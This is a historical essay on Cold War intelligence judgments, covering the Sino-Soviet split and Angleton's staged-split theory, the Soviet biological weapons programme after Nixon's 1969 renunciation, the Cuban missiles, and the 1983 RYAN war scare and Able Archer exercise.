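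Three developments changed the agencies' minds that year. In July the Soviet government suddenly ordered its technical experts to leave China within a month. Soviet and Chinese delegates argued angrily at a series of communist meetings, ending with a conference of 81 parties in Moscow in November. Most important, American and friendly intelligence services obtained copies of letters the two parties had been circulating among other communists. In February 1961 the Sino-Soviet Studies Group devoted almost half of an Esau paper to three of them: a Soviet letter of June, the Chinese reply of September and the Soviet answer of November. From the letters, the analysts confirmed the disputes they had inferred from propaganda and learned of some they had missed.

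The withdrawal of the experts was strong evidence because it harmed China, and the agencies later blamed it for a considerable part of the damage to the country's economy. The letters were strong evidence because the two parties were trying to win over other communists and had not published them. Even so, the agencies' view changed only partly. ChinaTalk's essay on the studies group, *Heretics in the CIA*, quotes the December 1960 estimate as predicting that the "alliance against the West will hold together."

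Many senior officials were harder to convince. In December 1959 Vice President Nixon asked whether Soviet leader Khrushchev might be trying to fake a quarrel. In June 1960 President Eisenhower told Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek that none of the world leaders he had recently spoken to saw a split developing.

In the spring of 1962 President Kennedy asked three of the country's most experienced Soviet specialists to comment on the February estimate. George Kennan expected relations between the Soviet Union and China to ease. He thought the military standoff with the West would leave them "little choice but to repress their differences and carry on." Charles Bohlen was inclined to agree, although he saw "not the slightest sign" that they were resolving the basic dispute. Llewellyn Thompson thought the estimate somewhat exaggerated the likelihood of a break.

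Kennan acknowledged the quarrel but thought pressure from the West would outweigh it, a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. In July 1963 the CIA produced a memorandum called *Implications of the Sino-Soviet Rupture for the US*. Thirteen days later John McCone, the agency's director, told the National Security Council that he did not expect a final break.

### Golitsyn and the staged split

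Nixon's suspicion soon gained support inside the CIA. In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki. In August 1962 he reportedly told his American debriefers that the Sino-Soviet split was real, but one of them asked whether it might be a sophisticated Soviet deception, and Golitsyn soon adopted the idea. *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden 2011), a CIA history of the affair, reports that by the end of 1962 he was telling McCone that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the splits with China and Yugoslavia were all deceptions. In 1963 he added that the Soviet Union had invaded Hungary in 1956 partly to make the bloc look divided.

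James Angleton, who ran the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff from 1954 to 1974, believed most of this. He and Golitsyn thought they had found a Soviet conspiracy, more than fifty years old, to deceive and undermine the West. They called it the "Master Plan," and colleagues later called the theory the "Monster Plot." In 1966 Angleton told the head of French internal counterintelligence that the communist countries secretly agreed on their goals and then each dealt with the West in its own way. On this view, even real differences between communist governments were part of the plan.

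Angleton had some good reasons for suspicion. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police created or took over the Trust, a supposed underground movement against the new government. Russian exiles and several Western intelligence services supported it until the police arrested its leaders. From 1948 to 1952 the Polish security service, with Soviet help, did much the same with WiN, a resistance organization that the Americans and British were supporting. American codebreakers also found signs that the Soviets had about 300 sources of various kinds inside the US government during the Second World War.

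Angleton had also seen a deception succeed from the inside. He served in London in 1943 and 1944, when the British were using captured German agents to feed false information to Germany. One of his contacts there was Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who later represented his service in Washington. During that posting, Philby visited the CIA 113 times and met Angleton on at least 22 of the visits. He had been working for the Soviets throughout, which became certain when he fled to Moscow in 1963.

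These cases showed that Soviet intelligence could deceive Western services for years. But the Trust and WiN were fairly small organizations that the secret police controlled. Staging the split would have required two governments to fool most of their own officials and dozens of foreign communist parties. The earlier deceptions also ended with arrests once they had served their purpose. By 1969 the supposed deception had lasted about a decade and gained the Soviets little. Much of the American leadership had not believed the split was real, and when American leaders did act on it, they moved closer to China at the Soviet Union's expense.

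### How the theory survived the evidence

In 1959 the head of the KGB did call for more disinformation operations against the West, and another source reported something similar. Golitsyn inferred from this that a secret department must be running one large deception. Angleton then reasoned from Britain's wartime deception of Germany, in which the British could read German messages and so knew which lies the Germans believed. The KGB would need the same kind of feedback, and moles inside the CIA could provide it. Angleton therefore took it as certain that there were moles and that the only question left was who they were.

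This conclusion discredited nearly every other source. If the CIA contained moles, they would report any Soviet official who secretly offered to help, and the KGB would arrest him or take control of him. A volunteer who remained free to meet the Americans must therefore be working for the KGB, and a second volunteer who confirmed his story must be a plant too. By this reasoning, Golitsyn was the only honest KGB defector, because only he described the plot.

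Angleton applied this reasoning to the split itself. He decided that Dmitriy Polyakov and Aleksey Kulak, two Soviet intelligence officers secretly working with the FBI, had helped make the split look real. He thought the same of Mikhail Klochko, a Soviet scientist who had defected to Canada. He therefore took reports that the quarrel was genuine as further evidence that it was staged.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a genuine volunteer brings valuable secrets 60 percent of the time and a planted one only 10 percent, because the KGB dislikes giving secrets away. An analyst who starts out undecided and then receives valuable secrets should be about 86 percent confident that the volunteer is genuine. But if the analyst decides that the KGB will give away whatever it takes to be convincing, a planted volunteer would also bring valuable secrets 60 percent of the time, and receiving them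 should leave the analyst undecided. Angleton went further and treated the volunteers as plants, although by his own reasoning the evidence could not support that conclusion either.

A theory of deception becomes impossible to refute when it assumes that the deceiver will accept any loss. It would have helped to decide in advance how much the Soviets would plausibly sacrifice to keep up a pretense. They might print hostile articles, which would do them little harm, but they would be much less likely to cripple an ally's industry, give up the names of their own spies or fight along the Chinese border. Any of these could be part of a deception, but the greater the sacrifice, the better an analyst's reasons for thinking so should be.

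The theory made one prediction that investigators could check, that the CIA was full of moles. In October 1964 Golitsyn named five suspects and said there could be thirty. The FBI accepted only his accusation against Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had already left the CIA. Orlov was also the only mole Golitsyn had described in his first debriefings. Royden found that all the other accusations came from Golitsyn's theories about KGB methods and his reading of CIA files, which Angleton had arranged for him to see.

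### What the theory cost the CIA

Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer, first contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said that he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. The CIA had good reason to check this carefully, but its polygraph examiner said he was told beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. CIA officers then kept Nosenko in isolation and interrogated him for more than three years. He had lied about his rank and some other fairly minor matters, which added to the CIA's suspicion. In 1968 the FBI and the CIA's Office of Security both concluded that he was genuine. By then he had provided information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of their agents or contacts.

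The search for moles also damaged careers. Peter Karlow resigned under pressure in 1963, although the FBI had concluded that he was not the man Golitsyn described. Richard Kovich's career stalled over an accusation the FBI found no basis for. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Kovich's family and Karlow.

The worst effect was probably that the CIA missed intelligence, because officers who believed that the KGB controlled every volunteer had little reason to recruit any. Veterans told Royden that operations against the Soviet Union were paralyzed. But the agency did keep working with Polyakov, whom Angleton had dismissed as a plant, and he became one of its most productive Soviet sources. In the mid-1980s two real moles, Robert Hanssen at the FBI and Aldrich Ames at the CIA, confirmed Polyakov's betrayal to the Soviets, who executed him.

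Royden relied mostly on studies by CIA officers from the period, several of whom had sided with Nosenko, and not everyone accepts their version. Tennent Bagley, one of Nosenko's first debriefers, denied in a 2007 book that he had ever thought Nosenko genuine. The theory had less effect on the CIA's analysis of China than on its spying. Ford says only a minority in the agency thought the split was a fraud, and the estimates after 1962 did not adopt the idea.

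### What the belief in one bloc did to policy

In January 1962, the State Department's senior staff began to discuss what a permanent Sino-Soviet split might offer the United States. One participant wrote that you could "hear the ice of 12 years begin to snap and crackle." But little came of it. Lyndon Johnson became president in late 1963 and was soon absorbed by the war in Vietnam, where the Soviet Union and China both appeared to be supporting the North.

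American leaders took Soviet and Chinese aid to North Vietnam as a sign that the bloc was still united, which strengthened the case for fighting there. But some of that aid resulted from the two powers' competition for North Vietnam's loyalty. In an Esau paper of March 1962, CIA analysts judged that North Vietnam was receiving vastly more aid from both countries because of their dispute. In another, from December 1965, they concluded that a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing had long delayed badly needed Soviet equipment and technicians on their way to Vietnam.

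Historians disagree about how badly the agencies performed. Ford emphasizes how far the estimates and most policymakers lagged behind the CIA's dissenters. Suettinger calls the estimates sound and cautious, though he faults them for overrating ideological solidarity in the 1950s. He sees little point in asking who was right first, since academic experts were drawing similar conclusions. Song thinks American views started to loosen in 1956, after Khrushchev denounced Stalin. That fits the analysts better than it fits Nixon and Eisenhower, who were still doubtful in 1960.

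It is also unclear how much recognizing the split earlier would have changed. ChinaTalk credits the Sino-Soviet Studies Group with preparing the way for Nixon's opening to China. Ford claims less for his colleagues. He thinks the opening had to wait until the commitment in Vietnam was shrinking and a Republican was president, because voters were less likely to suspect a Republican of being soft on communism.

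China might have refused an earlier approach. Suettinger finds nothing in its official statements of the 1950s and 1960s to suggest that it wanted better relations. By August 1969, after the border fighting, the American agencies had accepted that the two communist powers were enemies, but they still thought it unlikely that China would substantially change its hostile policy toward the United States. Nixon visited Beijing two and a half years later.

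## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the hidden Soviet programme

While Angleton was looking for a staged quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, Soviet leaders were preparing a real deception about biological weapons, and American analysts missed most of it. These weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or sicken people, livestock or crops. Many people in the Soviet weapons program made the opposite error, believing that the United States was playing a trick when it gave up its own biological weapons in good faith.

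### Nixon's decision and the 1972 convention

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give them up and do only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said he had ordered a study of the subject soon after taking office, the first in more than fifteen years. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that American research would create a technology other states could copy. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that he had Kissinger tell the White House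 staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have done it.

By 1972 the army had destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, and the National Cancer Institute took over most of the buildings at Fort Detrick. In 1975 a Senate committee discovered that CIA officers had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin in spite of Nixon's orders. A suspicious observer could point to this breach, but it was very far from a weapons program.

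Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed it at first and accepted it in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and on-site inspections from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in April 1972, therefore prohibited making and keeping the weapons but included no way to check compliance. A few months before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of its own weapons program.

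### Why Soviet officials distrusted the renunciation

The Soviet papers from the time of that decision are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) adds that none of the officers who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny it or call it defensive. So historians have to infer how Soviet leaders interpreted Nixon's announcement from a few events at the time and from what scientists said decades later.

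In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to see the former weapons buildings that the cancer institute was taking over. He complained that the visit was superficial. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, noticed that the Russians did not seem impressed and wondered whether they suspected that the weapons work was still going on.

The best-known later witness is Ken Alibek, who was first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the main Soviet biological weapons organization, from 1988 until he left in 1992. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he writes that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement. They noticed that an army medical unit had moved into Fort Detrick and that former weapons scientists had joined it. The unit's official job was defense against biological attack, but Biopreparat also had a harmless official purpose,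 so they assumed the Americans were hiding a weapons programme too.

Alibek was about nineteen when Nixon made the announcement, and he joined the program in 1975. His "we" can describe the attitude he found there, but he did not witness how the leadership reacted in 1969. Others support his account of the attitude. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the program, all of whom had been required to attend KGB briefings. Officers told them that the United States was doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union must do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was crude propaganda.

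Soviet officers also tended to interpret American behavior by Soviet norms. In 1970 a US Army journal led with an article about "ethnic weapons" that would harm only certain populations. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks this affected how the Soviet military took it. In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a report on a talk by Leitenberg, Wellerstein (2012) puts the Soviet reasoning more bluntly, saying the Soviets were sure the Americans were cheating because that is what they would have done.

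It is less clear whether the top leaders believed this. Alibek came to think that the most senior officials must have known there was no American programme, since Soviet intelligence was very good and never found any real evidence of one. He thought they kept up the fiction to give the scientists a sense of urgency. This is a guess, though Leitenberg also finds that Soviet agencies could never say where the American work was supposedly happening.

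Some people had reasons to promote the story whether or not they believed it. Soviet genetics was just starting to recover from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with the West in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing biological weapons program, faced colleagues who thought nuclear missiles had made it useless. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had lied and moved the work to companies and universities.

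The belief that Nixon was lying could have removed a reason to stop the Soviet program, but it cannot have started it, because the program dates from 1928. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff also found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967 in which Soviet leaders ordered preparations to answer American work on chemical and biological weapons, which was real at the time.

In December 1991 Alibek visited four American sites as one of a group of Soviet inspectors. According to The New York Review of Books, his superior, General Kalinin, had told him before the trip to bring back evidence that the American program still existed, whatever he saw. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Alibek saw dust on the floor of one old weapons building and met scientists grafting bird skin onto mice in another. He decided that the program was over. A colonel in the group made the bus stop so that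 he could climb a water tower to check that it really was one. In Moscow afterward, Kalinin helped write a summary for the Kremlin claiming that the visit had proved the program still existed.

Nixon had done most of what a government can do on its own to show that it has given something up. But a laboratory would be empty after either a genuine closure or a secret move, so seeing an empty one could not reassure anyone who already suspected a move. Regular inspections of sites chosen by the other side would have been harder to explain away, though the colonel might still have done so. Current proposals for showing restraint in AI face the same difficulty.

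### The double agent

American intelligence may have made Soviet disbelief worse. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army began feeding the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research in 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons program. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Wellerstein points out that the Americans could not take them back. The Soviets would have had little reason to believe an announcement that the earlier reports were lies.

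Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, named Dmitriy Polyakov as one of the channels that carried American lies to the Soviets. If Garthoff is right, Angleton had it backwards when he thought that Polyakov was bringing Soviet lies to the Americans.

It is uncertain whether the messages changed any decision. The timing fits, since Soviet leaders were deciding on the expansion between 1969 and 1971, but Ovchinnikov's lobbying in the same period would explain it just as well. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book, but according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they say only that it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Zilinskas later listed six factors behind the decision and did not include the operation. Leitenberg also reports that there is no mention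 of the American messages in the Central Committee papers available to researchers, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a choice made fifteen years earlier.

### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat by a top secret order in 1971. Officially it was a civilian organization for the drug industry, but it reported to the Fifteenth Directorate of the General Staff, the army department that Smirnov headed. The Ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health had their own weapons facilities, and the Military-Industrial Commission oversaw the work until a weapon was ready for the army.

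Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in the programme, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. According to the New York Review of Books, the programme employed 60,000 people by the time the Soviet Union collapsed and spent close to a billion dollars in 1990. Scientists bred plague bacteria that resisted antibiotics, and altered the surfaces of microbes so that vaccines would not work against them and laboratories would struggle to identify them. But the weapons in storage in 1990 still contained ordinary strains.

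The Soviet biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear one, because after 1975 its existence was illegal. Alibek, an army colonel, never wore his uniform and carried separate military and civilian identity documents. According to Wellerstein's notes from Leitenberg's talk, only about four people at the top of the government knew the full story in Gorbachev's time.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish what the Soviet weapons were for. Alibek says that at a meeting in 1988 he calculated how much anthrax the army would need for SS-18 missiles to attack American cities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that engineers never completed or tested a warhead to carry it. Leitenberg adds that the army's sprayers and bombs could not have reached the United States, apart from Alaska. He accepts parts of Alibek's account, rejects others, and has advised against relying on it without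 checking.

The hidden Soviet programme was deliberate, illegal and centrally funded, and officials lied about it for two decades. But it grew partly because biologists wanted laboratories and a general wanted to keep his department. An American analyst who inferred a settled plan to wipe out American cities with biological weapons would have been wrong about the programme's purpose, but much less wrong than one who thought there was no programme.

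### What American analysts saw

American agencies saw very little of the Soviet programme for most of the 1970s, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the intelligence from that decade "meager and often of dubious value." The Soviets had misjudged the Americans, and Christopher Davis, who had worked on the subject in British defense intelligence, described a similar mistake in the West. He told PBS that many people there assumed the Russians would not develop biological weapons because the Americans had dropped them as useless.

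In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. That autumn a Russian magazine in West Germany reported the outbreak, and by early 1980 it was describing an explosion at a secret military site and about a thousand deaths. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts found possible confirmation in satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring, but only after these reports prompted them to look more carefully.

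Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax often infects livestock and people can catch it from them. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a formerly secret paper from a March 1980 file, shows that American agencies rejected this explanation but disagreed about how much else to conclude. An interagency committee considered other explanations, including a vaccine accident, and found that none fit. It judged that the site had a "high probability" of an active weapons program. The State Department agreed that the outbreak involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

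The committee was right, but the argument over whether tainted meat had caused the outbreak went on for years. Meselson, who had urged Nixon's renunciation, talked to Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and found their account plausible. American intelligence officials were still assessing the Soviet explanations in April 1988. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, Einsel (1988) briefed the CIA's deputy director on a public meeting about them.

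After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk to find out where the victims had been. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died along the same line farther south, and a north wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. An airborne leak would have made people ill downwind, whereas bad meat would have made them ill wherever it was sold. The pattern was real, unlike in the case of the London bombs, where Clarke's count showed no pattern beyond chance. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* gives 68 deaths, so people who had doubted the early figure of a thousand were right about that.

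Even an analyst who was sure about Sverdlovsk knew about only one of dozens of sites. Western governments learned the scale of the program from people who left it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain, and British and American officials questioned him at length. Officials who shared Angleton's suspicion of defectors might have dismissed him as a plant, but in March 1990 the two governments asked the Soviet Union to end the program. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further occasions when Western leaders and diplomats raised it with Gorbachev or his foreign minister.

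Gorbachev repeatedly told Western leaders that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons programme. Historians need not rely on conflicting testimony about this, because some of the internal Soviet papers are available. The journalist David E. Hoffman (2010) published several in translation, and they show the leadership debating how to keep up the cover story. According to Leitenberg, Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme.

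In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. Leitenberg says that the United States forced the admission. That September Russia promised to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but it never did. The government withdrew Yeltsin's admission after Vladimir Putin came to power and has since maintained that the work was purely defensive.

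### The missiles in Cuba

American agencies had missed another Soviet plan in 1962. That summer the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba, including anti-aircraft missiles. In Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, dated 19 September, the agencies considered whether Moscow would also send nuclear missiles able to hit the United States. The first of these had already reached the island, but the agencies thought such a move unlikely. Though they acknowledged that it would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, they judged it "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and riskier than anything Soviet leaders had yet tried.

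CIA director John McCone guessed right about Cuba. He reasoned that the Soviets would not install such expensive air defenses unless they had something to hide from American spy planes. His argument was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because an American-backed force had invaded Cuba the year before, and a government that expected another attack would want anti-aircraft missiles anyway. A year later, McCone's suspicion led him to wrongly doubt the Sino-Soviet split, which is a reason to be careful about drawing lessons from either case.

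Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, later defended it. He argued that Khrushchev made a mistake by putting missiles in Cuba, and that analysts cannot be expected to foresee such mistakes. His argument has some merit, because past behavior is usually a good guide. But the agencies had judged the risk as they thought a sensible Soviet leader would, and Khrushchev judged it differently.

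Even if a hidden plan seems unlikely, that is also no reason to stop checking for one, and the drafters did say the possibility needed careful examination. But officials feared losing a U-2 spy plane to the new anti-aircraft missiles, and for more than five weeks no U-2 flew over the interior of western Cuba. When one did, on 14 October, it photographed the missile sites.

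## Operation RYAN and the Able Archer exercise of 1983

The men who commanded the Soviet armed forces in 1981 had lived through Germany's surprise invasion of June 1941, when Soviet leaders missed a real plan of attack. That year the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack, though no such plan existed. The search was called Operation RYAN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack."

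The National Security Archive (2018) published two secret speeches in which Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman, introduced the idea to his officers. In May 1981, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev present, Andropov said the intelligence service's main task was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy." He pointed to the American arms buildup, which was real, but he had no evidence that anyone intended to attack.

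His worry had a technical basis. In a top secret 1990 report, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which advises the White House, found that Soviet bombers would have needed many hours, perhaps days, to get ready for war, and that most missile submarines were usually in port. Crews could launch the missiles in silos within minutes, but probably no more than three political leaders could give the order. If an attack killed those leaders first, the missiles might never be launched. NATO was due to start placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. By Soviet calculations, these would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The United States gave the missile's range as 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists thought it was 2,500.

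Andropov's view of what the Americans wanted is less clear. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war," and added that he might be wrong. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who believed an attack could come at any moment.

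### What the KGB looked for

The KGB reasoned that nobody can start a nuclear war without preparing for it. Governments would have to consult one another in secret, move warheads and open shelters, and each step would leave a trace that an observer could report.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent instructions to its stations in Western countries, Japan and parts of the developing world. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) describes an attached list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out where leaders would shelter, check blood bank stocks, and watch missile depots and the heads of churches and banks. Headquarters warned them that an attack might be disguised as maneuvers.

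Later versions of the list were longer. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes an East German copy from November 1984. Its signs of war included unusually full parking lots at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, museums evacuating their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. The final list, from 1986, had 292 items.

The idea was reasonable, and by 1985 the CIA was compiling its own list of warning signs. Jones mentions US Army training material suggesting that an observer could have predicted the January 1991 attack on Iraq from the number of pizzas going to the Pentagon. But most of the KGB's signs also appear in peacetime. If, for illustration, each of the 292 had a 2 percent chance of turning up in any two weeks for some ordinary reason, headquarters would receive about six false warnings every two weeks. A blood drive is almost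 as likely in peacetime as before a war, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. Warheads leaving a depot would be much better evidence, although an exercise might explain that too.

The list was also based on a very centralized picture of the West, in which bankers, clergy, museum directors and generals would all act on the same secret decision and none of them would reveal it. The Soviet state worked more like this than Western countries did.

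Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. In his account, the London station ignored the requirements until it became clear that Moscow was serious, then sent reports that he later thought might have fed the alarm. An officer who reported a crowded parking lot might have thought it meant nothing, but an analyst in Moscow who received ten such reports could easily take them for ten separate confirmations, even though they all came from people answering the same question.

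### The computer that measured the danger

RYAN also included a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength. According to the PFIAB findings summarized in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), military and economic specialists built a database for it of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including the signs that agents reported from abroad. By 1984 the program put Soviet power at 45 percent of American power.

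KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority, so they treated a low Soviet score as a warning. According to the PFIAB, the program was also supposed to show when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a Soviet first strike might be justified.

The score could therefore get worse without any decision in Washington, simply because Soviet industry had a bad year or American industry had a good one. At best the program measured whether the United States could win a war, and the KGB treated this as an estimate of whether it would start one. Using 40,000 factors made the result look objective, but no number of factors could test the assumption that the United States would attack if it could win.

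In 1988 American intelligence agencies thought the program's results might have added to the KGB's sense of urgency, but Miles doubts that anyone relied on them in 1983. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time." A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about the project had not yet been made.

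### One plan out of many events

An analyst in Moscow looking for signs of an attack plan had plenty of events to cite. The table gives the reasons for five of them and how they looked to Soviet or allied officials.

| Event | Reason | How it looked from the East |
|---|---|---|
| Pershing II and cruise missiles, due in Europe in late 1983 | NATO decided on them in 1979, before Reagan was president, to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles | Weapons for killing the Soviet leadership in a first strike |
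| Reagan's missile defense plan, March 1983 | A hope of stopping incoming missiles, perhaps in twenty years | A shield against the few Soviet missiles that survived a first strike |
| Korean airliner over Soviet territory, 1 September 1983 | The plane strayed there by mistake, and a Soviet fighter shot it down | A "sophisticated provocation" by American special services |
| Invasion of Grenada, October 1983 | A coup, the murder of the prime minister, and concern for American students there | A sign that the United States was less restrained than it had seemed |
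| NATO's Autumn Forge maneuvers, 1983 | An annual series of exercises | Hard to tell from a real deployment for war |

The events had mostly separate causes, but each could seem like part of a plan for a first strike. In such a plan, the missiles would destroy the Soviet command, the shield would stop any retaliation, and the maneuvers would hide the preparations.

Some of the pressure did come from a common policy. Reagan was expanding the armed forces and wanted the Soviet Union to feel it. American warships and aircraft repeatedly approached Soviet territory, and in the spring of 1983 navy planes carried out a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. According to a National Security Agency history, these actions were "calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." Soviet officials who thought Washington was trying to intimidate them were right. But intimidation doesn't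 require an intention to attack, and the same flights would have taken place whether or not Washington had that intention.

### Able Archer

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In 1983 it was the last exercise in the Autumn Forge series. In the script, the Soviet side invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes.

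The 1983 exercise introduced new procedures for releasing weapons and moved simulated forces through every stage of alert. According to the PFIAB, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Earlier in Autumn Forge, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence. Soviet planners had reason to suspect maneuvers, since their own army had used them in 1968 to cover the movement of troops into Czechoslovakia.

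The Soviet response was much larger than in previous years. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany went on heightened alert. If the order applied to all of them, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to take off within thirty minutes. The chief of the Soviet air forces also put an air army in Poland on alert, and according to an NSA report, this included preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons." Jones, Blanton and Harper add that Soviet helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet aircraft flew only intelligence missions, probably so that as many aircraft as possible would be available for combat.

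Leonard Perroots was then the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe. His 1989 account appears in an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records of Reagan's foreign policy. On 5 November he read about the alert in East Germany and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of the real American forces, and Perroots advised him to keep watching because there was too little evidence to justify raising it.

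Perroots did not yet know about the nuclear preparations in Poland. The NSA report describing them is dated 2 December, three weeks after the exercise ended. American intelligence was slow to notice that the Soviet planes had stopped flying, because the pause included a weekend and the 7 November holiday. Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known everything.

According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from State Orange, the NATO alert stage that the exercise was simulating. If Minter had raised the real alert, Soviet intelligence would have seen almost exactly what it had predicted. The Soviet Union might then have escalated further, giving American officers more reason to do the same, as in the spiral model. The PFIAB judged that Perroots and his colleagues "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance."

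### How close was the danger?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger." It thought Soviet military leaders might have been seriously concerned that Able Archer was cover for a real attack, but admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. Nate Jones, who spent years at the National Security Archive getting the records released, thinks both the fear and the danger were real. The Archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was "imminent," but argues that the missiles and the confrontation made war by miscalculation more likely.

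Miles thinks even the fear is largely a myth. He argues that nearly every account of a near miss goes back to Gordievsky, and that no one has found the urgent telegram about an American alert that Gordievsky remembered receiving during the exercise. He also cites records from the Soviet Union's allies, which show that East German military intelligence knew the exercise's script beforehand and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, saw no sign of preparations for war. Miles names Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny among the other scholars who doubt that the exercise nearly caused a war.

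Soviet leaders' behavior also suggests that they did not expect an imminent attack. The Politburo, the top committee of the Communist Party, held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down the airliner in September, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff immediately accepted his decision. Commanders who expected an attack at any moment would probably have been harder to convince.

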